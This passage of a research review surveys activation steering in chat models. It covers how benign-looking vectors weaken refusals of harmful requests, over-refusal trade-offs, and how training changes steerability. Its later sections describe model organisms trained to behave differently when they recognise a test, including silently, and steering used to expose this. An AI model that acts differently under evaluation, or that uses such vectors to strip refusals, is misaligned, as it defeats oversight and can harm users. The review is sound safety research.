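### Vectors built to make a model more useful

A developer would normally choose a vector for a purpose and apply it for every user. Xiong and colleagues tested two such vectors, both built from harmless data, in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma 7B chat models. They made the *compliance vector* by contrasting agreement with refusal in replies to harmless requests, and the *JSON vector* by adding a formatting instruction to ordinary requests.

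Both vectors had their intended effects. The compliance vector lowered refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% in Gemma and from 9% to 6% in Llama-2. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON replies by 6 to 13 percentage points.

Both vectors made every model comply more often with harmful requests, as tested on 400 requests from the HarmBench benchmark with no adversarial rewording. The compliance vector had the larger effect, raising Llama-3's rate of harmful compliance from 2% to 38.5%. This increase outweighed any benefit, since Llama-3 had refused only 2% of harmless requests before steering.

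That result is less surprising because the compliance vector targets refusal itself. Joad and colleagues found that directions for different kinds of refusal have much the same effect when added to a model's activations, so a vector meant to reduce unnecessary refusals could easily weaken necessary ones too.

The JSON vector is more informative because a data format has no obvious connection with safety. Adding it raised Llama-2's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%. Unlike a mask, the vector leaves the model free to open with an apology, and the model still refused most of them.

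In a preliminary test, Xiong and colleagues included harmful prompts in the data for the compliance vector. The new vector kept the benefit on harmless requests and weakened refusals less than the original did.

### Trait vectors can push refusals either way

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for personality traits and opinions in six Llama, Gemma and Qwen chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On plain JailbreakBench requests, the vectors typically changed the rate of harmful compliance by less than 15 percentage points. One exception was a vector for self-awareness, which raised the rate in Qwen2.5-14B from 4% to 42%.

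A trait's meaning poorly predicted how steering toward it would affect compliance with harmful requests. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised compliance, as one might guess, but vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered it.

A lower rate of harmful compliance didn't always mean the model was better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. In the Qwen models, the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while the self-awareness vector reduced them. Both results fit the threshold example, in which a vector moves the scores of harmful and harmless requests together. If a vector makes the model refuse more requests of every kind, a developer who measured only harmful compliance would mistake the change for a safety improvement.

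### Other trained behaviour changes too

Refusal is only one of the dispositions that steering can disturb. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, compared five steering methods in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered each model to hallucinate less, to show less bias or to answer harmful requests, and used 17 datasets to see what else changed. They summarised the side effects as *entanglement*:

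entanglement = √(average of (score with steering − score without steering)²)

The average covers every dataset outside the target behaviour. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling and gives large changes more weight. If one of ten scores falls by 30 points and the others stay the same, the entanglement is 9.5 points, although the average change is 3 points.

Social behaviour, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations, changed most, along with moral and political judgement. The highest entanglement for these categories exceeded 10% in Llama and was around 5% in the other two models. Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2%. A developer who checks a steered model only on reasoning benchmarks would therefore miss most of the side effects.

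Steering Llama to contradict its source text less often also removed some of its refusals, made it much more biased and worsened its moral judgement. These effects appeared even with *conditional steering*, which applies the steering vector only when a prompt resembles those it is meant for. Steering against hallucination also moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right, so a side effect found in one model may be reversed in another.

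Refusal and moral judgement seem to be separate dispositions in some models. When steered to answer harmful requests, Llama did much worse on tests of explicit bias and everyday morality, while Qwen's scores barely changed.

Screening candidate vectors can reduce these problems. By default, Siu and colleagues rejected vectors that changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts too much. Without this check, entanglement increased in most cases and often more than doubled. Conditional steering reversed much of that increase while keeping the intended effect. It worked poorly against bias, probably because the bias prompts resembled the ordinary prompts used to calibrate the condition, so the vector switched on too often.

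### Three explanations for lost refusals

Li and colleagues trace the loss of refusals to overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction. For each vector, they measured its cosine similarity with the refusal direction and how steeply harmful compliance rose with steering strength. In five of the six models, similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in steepness between vectors, but it explained 2% in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B. These figures come from requests with adversarial wording, where steering had its clearest effects.

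The researchers then removed the overlap from each vector before adding it, using the formula that Arditi and colleagues had applied to activations. If the overlap caused all the damage, this should have eliminated it, but the average change in harmful compliance shrank by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models. The researchers suggest that refusal occupies more than one direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, or that later layers rebuild the removed component.

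Xiong and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the original and steered models at each token of 125 harmful answers. The divergence was largest over the first few tokens, where safety training also has its largest effect. On their account, steering makes the model less likely to open with a refusal, and the model then continues from whatever opening it has produced.

This evidence is suggestive, but a model often has the most options at the start of a response, so almost any vector might have its largest effect there. Steering also moved the model's activations for harmful prompts towards those for harmless ones. In a two-dimensional projection, 60.8% of harmful prompts crossed to the harmless side with the compliance vector and 58.2% with the JSON vector. The compliance vector weakened refusals much more than the JSON vector despite these nearly equal shares, so crossing to the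 harmless side cannot be the whole explanation.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that steering disturbs the computation behind refusal in a way that overlap with the refusal direction doesn't capture. The 30 most disruptive autoencoder features had an average cosine similarity of just 0.027 with that direction. Random directions in Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about ±0.016 (1/√4096), so the features overlapped with the refusal direction little more than chance would predict. The test covered only one refusal direction, so it doesn't rule out overlap with others.

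These explanations are partly compatible. A vector that reduces the refusal component of the activations should also make refusal openings less likely, so the first two may describe the same process at different stages. Overlap and general disturbance are harder to reconcile, but both could be at work, because Li and colleagues' two tests measure different things. They calculated each vector's slope as

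slope = [rate at α = 1.5 − rate at α = −1.5] / 3

If adding and subtracting a vector both raise harmful compliance by 10 points, the slope is zero. The slope therefore leaves out any effect that is the same in both directions, while the average change in the removal test includes it. This would explain why overlap predicts the slopes so well even though removing it helps so little.

Reversing each vector v would be a good way to separate the two causes. If overlap is responsible, v and −v should have opposite effects on refusals. If steering disrupts the model in general, both should weaken refusals. The test needs requests that the model refuses only some of the time, because a vector that strengthens refusal has no visible effect when the model already complies with 0% of harmful requests.

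Researchers could also remove several known refusal directions from random vectors and see whether harmful compliance still rises. To test the first-token account, they could leave the opening of the response unsteered and steer only what follows. If just as many refusals disappeared, steering the opening could not be the cause. Finally, they could compare the JSON vector with random vectors of the same length in the same model to see how much of its effect comes from its content.

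### Steering can reduce over-refusal and keep most refusals

A vector aimed at unnecessary refusals can cause smaller losses than those in Llama-3. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) tested five steering methods on four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The methods were meant to make the models answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play.

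One of the methods, partial orthogonalisation, is meant to separate mistaken refusals from justified ones. It computes one direction from harmless requests that sound dangerous and another from harmful requests, each relative to ordinary harmless requests. It subtracts from the first direction the part shared with the second, then removes what remains from the model's activations. The table shows results before and after steering with this method. The last two columns give the share of replies that a classifier judged safe.

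| Model | Answers harmless requests that sound dangerous | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe on adversarially worded requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 93% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 96% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 91% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 72% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

The models answered more harmless requests and remained about as safe on plain harmful ones. The other methods gave similar results, except that three lowered safety on plain harmful requests by 7 or 8 points in Llama-3.2-3B, and one lowered it by 10 in Llama-3.1-8B. General knowledge and mathematics scores mostly held up.

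The main caveat is that safety on adversarially worded requests fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of model and method.

How Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength helps explain both results. They picked the setting with the largest gap between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with plain harmful ones. This protected refusals of plain harmful requests, but they did not include adversarial requests when making the choice. In a plot of Qwen's activations, adversarially worded requests lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests may therefore also make it more willing to answer adversarially worded harmful ones.

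### Strengthening refusal only where it is needed

Steering can also add refusals that training failed to produce. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), amplified features that drive refusal and made a model more resistant to adversarial prompts. But the model's scores fell on several benchmarks, even for safe inputs. Adding the same vector to every prompt makes this trade-off hard to avoid.

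Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with one that depends on the prompt:

h′ = h + λΔh

Here λ is the strength and Δ is a matrix that turns the current activations into a steering vector. The method looks for a Δ that meets two conditions:

- For harmless prompts, Δh ≈ 0, so steering does almost nothing.
- For harmful prompts, Δh ≈ r, the refusal direction.

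The first condition relies on the *null space* of the harmless activations, meaning the directions in which they have no component. Suppose each activation consisted of only two numbers, with harmless prompts at (3, 0) and (5, 0) and a harmful prompt at (4, 2). A rule could multiply the refusal vector r by half the second number and add the result to the activation. This would leave the harmless prompts' activations unchanged, because their second number is zero. It would add all of r to the harmful prompt's activation, and half of r to that of an ambiguous prompt at (4, 1).

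Real activations have at least a small component in almost every direction. Sheng and colleagues therefore find the directions in which a large sample of harmless activations has the smallest components, and treat those components as zero. These directions form the columns of a matrix U, and the projection P = UUᵀ keeps only the part of an activation that lies along them. They set Δ = MP and choose M by regularised least squares, which brings MPh close to r for a sample of harmful prompts while penalising large values of MP to limit overfitting.

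The researchers tested the method on three chat models with seven kinds of adversarial harmful prompts. They also measured how often the models answered safe questions that sound dangerous and how many GSM8K math problems they solved. The table compares the method to two baselines, no steering and adding the same refusal vector to every prompt.

| Model and control | Adversarial prompts blocked | Safe questions answered | GSM8K solved |
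|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 48% | 92% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed vector | 100% | 4% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer | 92% | 91% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 21% | 97% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed vector | 100% | 72% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaSteer | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B, none | 25% | 82% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B, fixed vector | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlphaSteer | 98% | 79% | 79% |

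The fixed vector blocked nearly all the harmful prompts but made the models much less useful. AlphaSteer blocked almost as many and lowered scores on the harmless tests by at most 3 points. With a form of conditional steering that adds a refusal vector when a prompt looks harmful enough, none of the three models solved any of the mathematics problems. Sheng and colleagues think the method misclassified the problems as harmful requests.

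These results may be compatible with Goyal and Daumé's finding that adversarial prompts produce activations similar to those from harmless ones, though the two seem to conflict. Goyal and Daumé's plot shows only the two directions in which activations vary most. AlphaSteer uses the directions that harmless activations use least, and a difference in those directions could be missing from such a plot.

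The protection for harmless prompts depends on the sample used to find those directions, so an unusual harmless request could have a large component along one of them and trigger a refusal. AlphaSteer also blocks harmful prompts unevenly. In Llama, it blocked 63% of requests written in a cipher and at least 92% of each of the other six kinds. Sheng and colleagues list reasoning models and larger models as untested.

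## Does the way a model was trained change how it responds to steering?

Most of the steering experiments described so far used finished chat models, so they do not show whether different training would have made those models easier or harder to steer. Training could plausibly matter, because the effect of a steering vector depends on how the model's activations are arranged.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used contrasting answers to multiple-choice questions. The vectors worked on average, but for about a third of the test questions they made the intended answer less likely. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Steering worked best when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector, as measured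 by

d′ = (distance between the two averages) / (typical spread within each group)

If the groups' averages are 4 units apart and the spread is 1, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the spread is also 4, d′ is 1 and many examples from one group lie among those of the other. Training rearranges activations, so it could raise or lower d′. But Braun and colleagues tested only one model, and comparing training methods requires several copies of a model that differ only in their training.

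### Three kinds of safety training

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, made such copies. They started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and taught each to refuse harmful requests in three ways:

- **Plain fine-tuning** is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
- **Reasoning fine-tuning** does the same, but the safety examples include written reasoning about whether the request is harmful before the decision.
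- **ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimisation) trains on pairs of responses. It makes the preferred response more likely and also raises its odds relative to the rejected one.

The two kinds of fine-tuning used 16,000 harmless instructions and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs a rejected response for every prompt, so the researchers instead used 11,179 prompts matched to the dataset the safety examples came from. Differences between ORPO and the other methods could therefore come partly from the different training data.

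The table shows the models' behaviour before steering. Each cell gives the rate of harmful compliance on 2,000 adversarially worded requests, then the rate of over-refusal on 250 harmless ones.

| Model | Base | Plain fine-tuning | Reasoning fine-tuning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5%, 6.0% | 47.8%, 59.6% | 45.3%, 42.8% | 21.8%, 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.1%, 0.4% | 44.2%, 36.0% | 38.6%, 0.8% | 3.4%, 31.6% |
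| Qwen3-8B | 51.2%, 17.2% | 35.3%, 62.4% | 36.6%, 24.0% | 18.8%, 32.0% |

ORPO produced the lowest harmful compliance in every model. Reasoning fine-tuning produced less over-refusal than plain fine-tuning, and in Gemma it produced almost none.

### Training moves the refusal direction

The researchers then used the difference of means on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to compute a refusal direction at every layer of each model. Each training method produced a different direction, and all of them differed from the base model's. In all three models, the directions after plain fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction after reasoning fine-tuning.

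In Gemma, for example, the cosine similarity between the plain and ORPO directions fell from 0.8 in the middle layers to 0.72 in the late ones. Resampling the prompts gave directions with similarities above 0.9 in Llama and Gemma, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain the gap. In the trained Qwen models, resampling gave similarities of only 0.7 to 0.8 in the early and middle layers, so small differences there are hard to interpret.

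The directions also differed in length, measured relative to the average size of the activations. After plain fine-tuning or ORPO, they were longest in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen. After reasoning fine-tuning, they grew gradually longer from layer to layer, without a sharp peak.

A vector built for one version of a model may work poorly on another. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports a test of this using vectors from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. The vectors represented habits such as checking an answer or changing strategy. The experiment mapped them into the activations of a related model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and steered it with four of them at nine strengths. The habits, accuracy and length of the reasoning did not change steadily with strength. The mapping may have caused this failure, so the result doesn't show that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct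 lacks usable directions of its own.

### How the trained models responded

Nguyen and colleagues steered each Gemma and Qwen model with its own refusal direction. They chose the layers in two ways, based on the idea that a model first recognises harm and later carries out the refusal. The *recognition layers* are the five where the refusal direction is longest relative to the activations. The *execution layers* are the five that most affect refusal in *activation patching*, which runs the model on a harmful prompt but replaces one layer's activations with those from a harmless prompt. The effect is

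(L_patched − L_harmful) / (L_harmless − L_harmful)

where L is the logit of the likeliest refusal token minus that of the likeliest compliance token. A value of 0 means the replacement made no difference, and 1 means the model responded as it does to the harmless prompt.

The next table shows the results of steering towards refusal on 250 adversarial harmful requests and 200 MMLU questions, with the strength α raised from 0 to 20.

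| Model and training | Layers | Harmful compliance | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, plain | Recognition | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% |
| Gemma, plain | Execution | 43.2% → 39.6% | 53.5% → 55.5% |
| Gemma, reasoning | Recognition | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| Gemma, reasoning | Execution | 38.0% → 32.8% | 41.0% → 40.5% |
| Qwen, plain | Recognition | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
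| Qwen, plain | Execution | 31.2% → 20.4% | 58.5% → 59.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | Recognition | 16.4% → 7.6% | 49.5% → 34.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | Execution | 18.8% → 8.4% | 57.0% → 56.5% |
| Qwen, reasoning | Both (the same layers) | 32.4% → 30.8% | 64.5% → 59.0% |

Steering reasoning-trained Gemma at its recognition layers cut harmful compliance by 18.8 points, compared with 5.2 at its execution layers (5.8 in the paper's text). Recognition-layer steering also had a larger effect on the reasoning-trained model than on the plain fine-tuned one when measured by odds, dividing the odds of harmful compliance by 2.7 and 1.4 respectively.

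The reasoning-trained Qwen model hardly responded to steering, so reasoning training doesn't always make refusal easier to steer. Qwen's recognition and execution layers were both layers 31 to 35 of 36, so the vector could affect only the last few layers. Depth may also explain some of the Gemma results. In reasoning-trained Gemma, the recognition layers were 22 to 26, while most of the execution layers were between 37 and 40. Layers 27 and 28 counted as execution layers in that model but as recognition layers after plain fine-tuning, so the labels don't identify fixed stages of the computation.

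In Qwen, stronger steering at the recognition layers also damaged general ability. In the plain model, a strength of 10 cut harmful compliance from 32.8% to 15.6% and left MMLU accuracy at 59.5%. Most of the loss in accuracy appeared between strengths of 10 and 20, where some of the further fall in harmful compliance may reflect broken answers.

Steering ORPO-trained Gemma towards refusal changed almost nothing, because the model already answered only 3.2% of the harmful requests. Steering it away from refusal was more useful, cutting over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4% while raising harmful compliance from 3.2% to 4.0%, or two more requests out of 250. Steering plain Qwen away from refusal at its execution layers cut over-refusal from 63.6% to 44.0% but raised harmful compliance by 8.4 percentage points.

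Llama responded worst. At a steering strength of 10, its MMLU accuracy fell from 35.5% to 0% after plain fine-tuning, from 31.5% to 4% after reasoning fine-tuning, and from 28.5% to 0% after ORPO. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so a score of zero means the steered model had stopped giving usable answers. We can infer little from it about whether the model still had the knowledge. The unsteered scores were also not far above guessing.

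The researchers explain the collapse by an overlap between safety and general ability in Llama's activations, but the size of the vector may be a simpler explanation. Their formula for the refusal direction divides it by the average length of the model's activations. If they steered with this scaled vector, a strength of 10 would disturb a model with short activations more, relative to the length of those activations. Comparing the three training methods within one model is safer than comparing different models, and in Llama all three methods led to nearly the same collapse.

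### Some of the differences are within the noise

Each steering result comes from a single run, but the runs at zero strength show roughly how much results vary. With α = 0 the vector adds nothing, so the choice of layers should not matter, but ORPO-trained Qwen scored 49.5% on MMLU in one zero-strength run and 57.0% in the other. Two runs of ORPO-trained Gemma with the same settings also differed on 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7%), with the model refusing in one run and answering in the other. For comparison, steering reduced over-refusal by 11.2 points.

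Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. The effect was 18.8 points in reasoning-trained Gemma and 8 points in plain Gemma. With 250 requests, the margin of error on that 10.8-point difference is about 11 points if the results are independent. The true margin is probably smaller because every run used the same requests. The contrast between the two methods is suggestive, and a few repeated runs could show whether it is real.

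Nguyen and colleagues also tried steering single *attention heads*, small components that move information between tokens. This had little effect on the version of Gemma trained with plain fine-tuning, and in the version trained with ORPO it slightly increased the over-refusal it was meant to reduce. They suggest that other components compensate when only one changes. In Llama, steering one head at a strength of 20 produced the word "I" over and over. But in at least one example the model just repeated the question even at a strength of zero, so the code that applied the vector may have disturbed the model by itself.

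### Fine-tuning may make steering less precise

All the trained models in that study had learned to refuse. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined social bias instead, comparing pretrained models with fine-tuned ones. Steering against stereotypes suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs.

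An overall bias score can hide this difference. Suppose a test gives a model a higher score for completing sentences sensibly and for preferring stereotyped completions no more than half the time. Steering that only removes irrelevant completions would improve the score without changing the preference for stereotypes. A developer looking only at the score would wrongly conclude that the vector had reduced bias.

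The researchers hypothesise that fine-tuning makes activations more *anisotropic*, meaning that they vary mostly along a few shared directions, which makes vectors for different behaviours more likely to overlap. This entanglement isn't inevitable, since steering hardly changed fine-tuned Gemma's MMLU scores after any of the three kinds of safety training. However, MMLU might miss a change in social behaviour.

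Reasoning training can also make a vector ineffective. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model of the same architecture trained on a stronger model's reasoning. They used questions that tempt people into errors such as ignoring how common something is. Raising the steering strength from −5 to +5 steadily lowered the Instruct model's rate of tempting wrong answers from 69% to 31%. In the reasoning model, the rate moved up and down by no more than 5 percentage points.

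The reasoning model's activations still separated the tempting answers from the others, so researchers can't always steer a model using a distinction they can read from its activations. The reasoning model's chain of thought may let it correct the vector's early effect, or the vector may have been too weak. Liu and Sreedhar tested only a constant vector at a fixed scale and don't rule out that other kinds of steering would work.

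### Some models recover while steering continues

A steered model sometimes breaks off and starts again. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five Llama and Gemma chat models everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. To steer with a sparse autoencoder feature, they added its vector at every token, at a strength set for that feature so that a model's first attempt at an answer would score about 30 out of 100.

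In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while a feature for body positions was active. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, though the second still contained a stray reference to optics.

Another model judged the responses, counting a new attempt only when the text explicitly started over. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and 3.8% of all its steered responses improved after a restart. For each of the four smaller models, the share that improved was under 1%. No restarts occurred in 7,892 trials without steering, so steering evidently caused them.

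The effect does not depend on autoencoder features. Steering vectors made from activations on random Wikipedia articles gave a rate of 3.6%, though with only 278 responses the true rate could be anywhere from 2.0% to 6.5%. Steering strength does matter, because weak steering gives the model nothing to correct and strong steering leaves it unable to write a coherent correction.

The measure does not count cases where a model drifts back to the question without saying so. The researchers tried a broader judge for these cases but abandoned it after it gave high scores to responses in which human raters saw little recovery.

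### A restart does not require detecting the vector

The model may restart because it detects interference with its activations. A simpler explanation is that it recognizes from its own text that it has gone off topic. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with *prefilling*, which supplies the beginning of the model's reply. They gave the same model, with steering switched off, the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses and let it continue.

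The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Steered runs on the same questions restarted 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of those restarts helped. The steered rate is low partly because the comparison left out responses that had corrected themselves early. Still, off-topic text can trigger a restart without steering, and active steering makes a restart less likely to improve the answer.

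That leaves the question of how a model stays on topic after restarting, when the vector is still pushing it away. Having just written a relevant sentence might be enough, since each token depends on the text before it. For 447 episodes of recovery, the researchers compared three kinds of text written under steering:

| Text before the scored continuation | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| No supplied opening | 8.7 |
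| Relevant opening written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

The relevant opening was as long as the text after the model's own restart. It raised the score by about 22 points, compared with about 46 for the restart. Recent relevant text thus accounts for roughly half of the recovery. The rest could come from the wording of the correction, which marks the earlier topic as wrong, or from some process inside the network that counteracts the vector.

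The comparison probably favours the natural restarts. An episode counted as a recovery only if the second attempt improved on the first, so the third row contains only successes. The continuations in the second row were not filtered this way. This difference in selection may account for some of the unexplained half.

### Removing features reduces restarts

McKenzie and colleagues looked for a process inside the network by searching for autoencoder features that respond differently when an answer matches its question than when it belongs to another question. They found 26 and removed their contribution from the activations during steering. The restart rate fell from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing 26 random features with similar activity gave a restart rate of 7.9%, so the fall wasn't a general effect of removing features.

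Three-quarters of the restarts remained, however, and the features do not clearly detect irrelevant text, since about half were no more active on mismatched answers than on matching ones. On 20 new questions, removing all 26 features lowered the restart rate from 9.6% to 5.9%, but with about 240 responses in each condition, that is a drop from only 23 restarts to 14.

The researchers also tried to train self-correction into Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote synthetic responses that wander off topic, admit the mistake and start again, and trained the model only on the part from the admission onwards. They mixed these with ordinary answers, varying the share of self-correction examples from 10% to 90%. They reset the steering strength for each trained model.

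Training on more self-correction examples made the model restart more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same, so the model had not become better at correcting itself. This result comes from one training recipe on one small model, trained without steering. Training a model to recover while a steering vector is active might improve its corrections more.

A single instruction had a similar effect in the 70B model. Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed it was going off topic raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7% and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. Again, the proportion of restarts that succeeded hardly changed.

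### Does safety training create resistance?

The experiment doesn't support reading the 70B model's recoveries as a trained defence against tampering. The vectors pushed the models towards irrelevant subjects, and McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering towards harmful content, honesty or evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested). A response about body positions is plainly a bad answer to a question about probability, but a fluent answer to a harmful request stays on topic, so it may give the model no comparable reason to start again.

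The five models also differ in size, architecture and training, and all are chat models. The higher rate in Llama-3.3-70B could come from its size alone, because there is no comparison of one large model with and without safety training. A model that did recover from steering in general might also undo steering meant to make it safer.

*AntiPaSTO* (2026) comes closer to the right comparison by using OLMo-3, whose developers published checkpoints from several stages of training. Safety-focused training made the model harder to steer towards or away from honesty, but reasoning-focused training did not. However, the method learns an adjustment to the model's weights instead of adding a vector to its activations, so the results may not carry over to activation steering.

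The same study also found an asymmetry that looked like resistance to steering but came mostly from where the optimisation started. Steering against a model's learned behaviour often made its output incoherent sooner than steering with it, as one would expect if training had made the behaviour hard to dislodge. But across 500 runs, only 8% of questions showed the asymmetry in the same direction for every random seed.

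Training a model to detect steering doesn't protect it from being steered either. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven chat models to report when someone had added a concept vector and to name the concept. The best, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts absent from its training and raised no false alarms. When the researchers steered five of the models towards particular wrong answers to factual questions, all five gave those answers more often after detection training than before, by 4 to 25 points.

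One reason is that strong steering often made the original models produce nonsense, which didn't count as the targeted answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen2.5-32B's responses were incoherent. The detection-trained models stayed fluent and more often gave the answer the vector pointed to. A model can therefore appear more resistant to steering because its output has become incoherent.

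Detection training also weakened refusals before any steering, raising Qwen2.5-32B's compliance rate from 1% to 23% on 100 harmful requests. With a compliance vector added, the detection-trained model complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original at every strength tested. That gap is 10 to 14 points larger than the 22-point gap without steering, so the training made refusals easier to steer away as well.

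## Can steering expose or remove behaviour that training installed?

Developers test a model before release to predict how it will behave afterwards, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Evaluators have therefore tried steering models to act as though nobody is testing them. If this works, steering can expose a trained disposition that an ordinary test would miss. But steering can also disturb a model, so any bad behaviour that appears might come from the steering rather than from training.

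### A model trained to act differently in tests

The method is easiest to check on a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, built a *model organism*, meaning a model deliberately trained to have a particular behaviour so that researchers can study it. They chose a harmless one, the use of type hints, which are optional notes in a Python program that state what kind of value a variable holds. Training had two steps:

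1. The model learned from documents about itself. One set described it as using type hints during evaluation but not in deployment (ordinary use after release). The other described a cue that always means the model is being tested.
2. Expert iteration, which samples responses and trains the model on the ones that show the desired behaviour, reinforced type hints in evaluation settings.

After training, the model wrote type hints more often in tests than in deployment. When Hua and colleagues added a steering vector to its activations, it behaved in tests as it would in deployment.

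They had computed that vector from the original model, before either training step. In the finished model, prompts about evaluation might also have activated the type-hint habit, so a vector computed from it could have included a component for type hints. Steering against that vector might have removed the type hints even if the model still recognised the test. The original model had no such habit, so its vector more likely works by changing whether the model treats the situation as a test. This matters even more with a real product, where evaluators don't know what hidden behaviour to look for.

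An older vector is useful only if later training leaves the model's representation of evaluation roughly unchanged. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined this in two Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They computed the evaluation direction at four stages of training, using Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs of prompts, which contrast talking to a real user with talking to an AI evaluator. The base model's direction had a cosine similarity to the later ones of only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. After supervised fine-tuning, the direction hardly changed, with similarities of at least 0.998 between stages.

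At a similarity of 0.72, a base-model vector of length 1 has a component of 0.72 along the later direction and 0.69 perpendicular to it. The perpendicular component's effects are harder to predict, so the best source for a vector is a version of the model that is late enough to share the finished model's representation but has not yet learned the behaviour under investigation. However, nobody had trained the Olmo models to act differently in tests, and such training might move the direction further.

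Heidari and colleagues found that steering towards evaluation made the models mention being tested more often, and that this effect grew with each stage of training, even after the steering direction had stabilised.

### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Evaluators often check for evaluation awareness by looking for remarks such as "this appears to be a test" in a model's reasoning. This can miss many cases where the model recognises a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

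Donnelly and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it to stop discussing evaluation or the symbol in its reasoning. When the model adds the symbol to an answer, it has apparently recognised a test without saying so.

They steered this model with a vector made from Hua and colleagues' prompts and the version of the model from before the new training. The table shows how often § appeared. In every column, the model had a system prompt stating that it belonged to the fictional family.

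| Prompts | No steering | Steered towards deployment | Steered towards evaluation | Told it is not an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 99.7% | 90.6% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 79.1% | 100.0% | 0.5% |
| BBH (reasoning) | 63.2% | 37.9% | 62.6% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 0.2% | 40.8% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real users' messages) | 14.8% | 0.9% | 37.5% | 0.2% |

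Steering towards deployment nearly eliminated the symbol where it was already uncommon, but left it on most MMLU and TruthfulQA answers. An evaluator who steered this model on a multiple-choice exam would still usually see it behave as though it was being tested.

A plain statement in the prompt worked much better, but the model may have been applying the rule from its training documents to what the prompt said. Telling the model that it was in deployment had little effect on the exam questions, and § still appeared on 98.3% of MMLU answers. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can still be under evaluation, so the two statements aren't equivalent.

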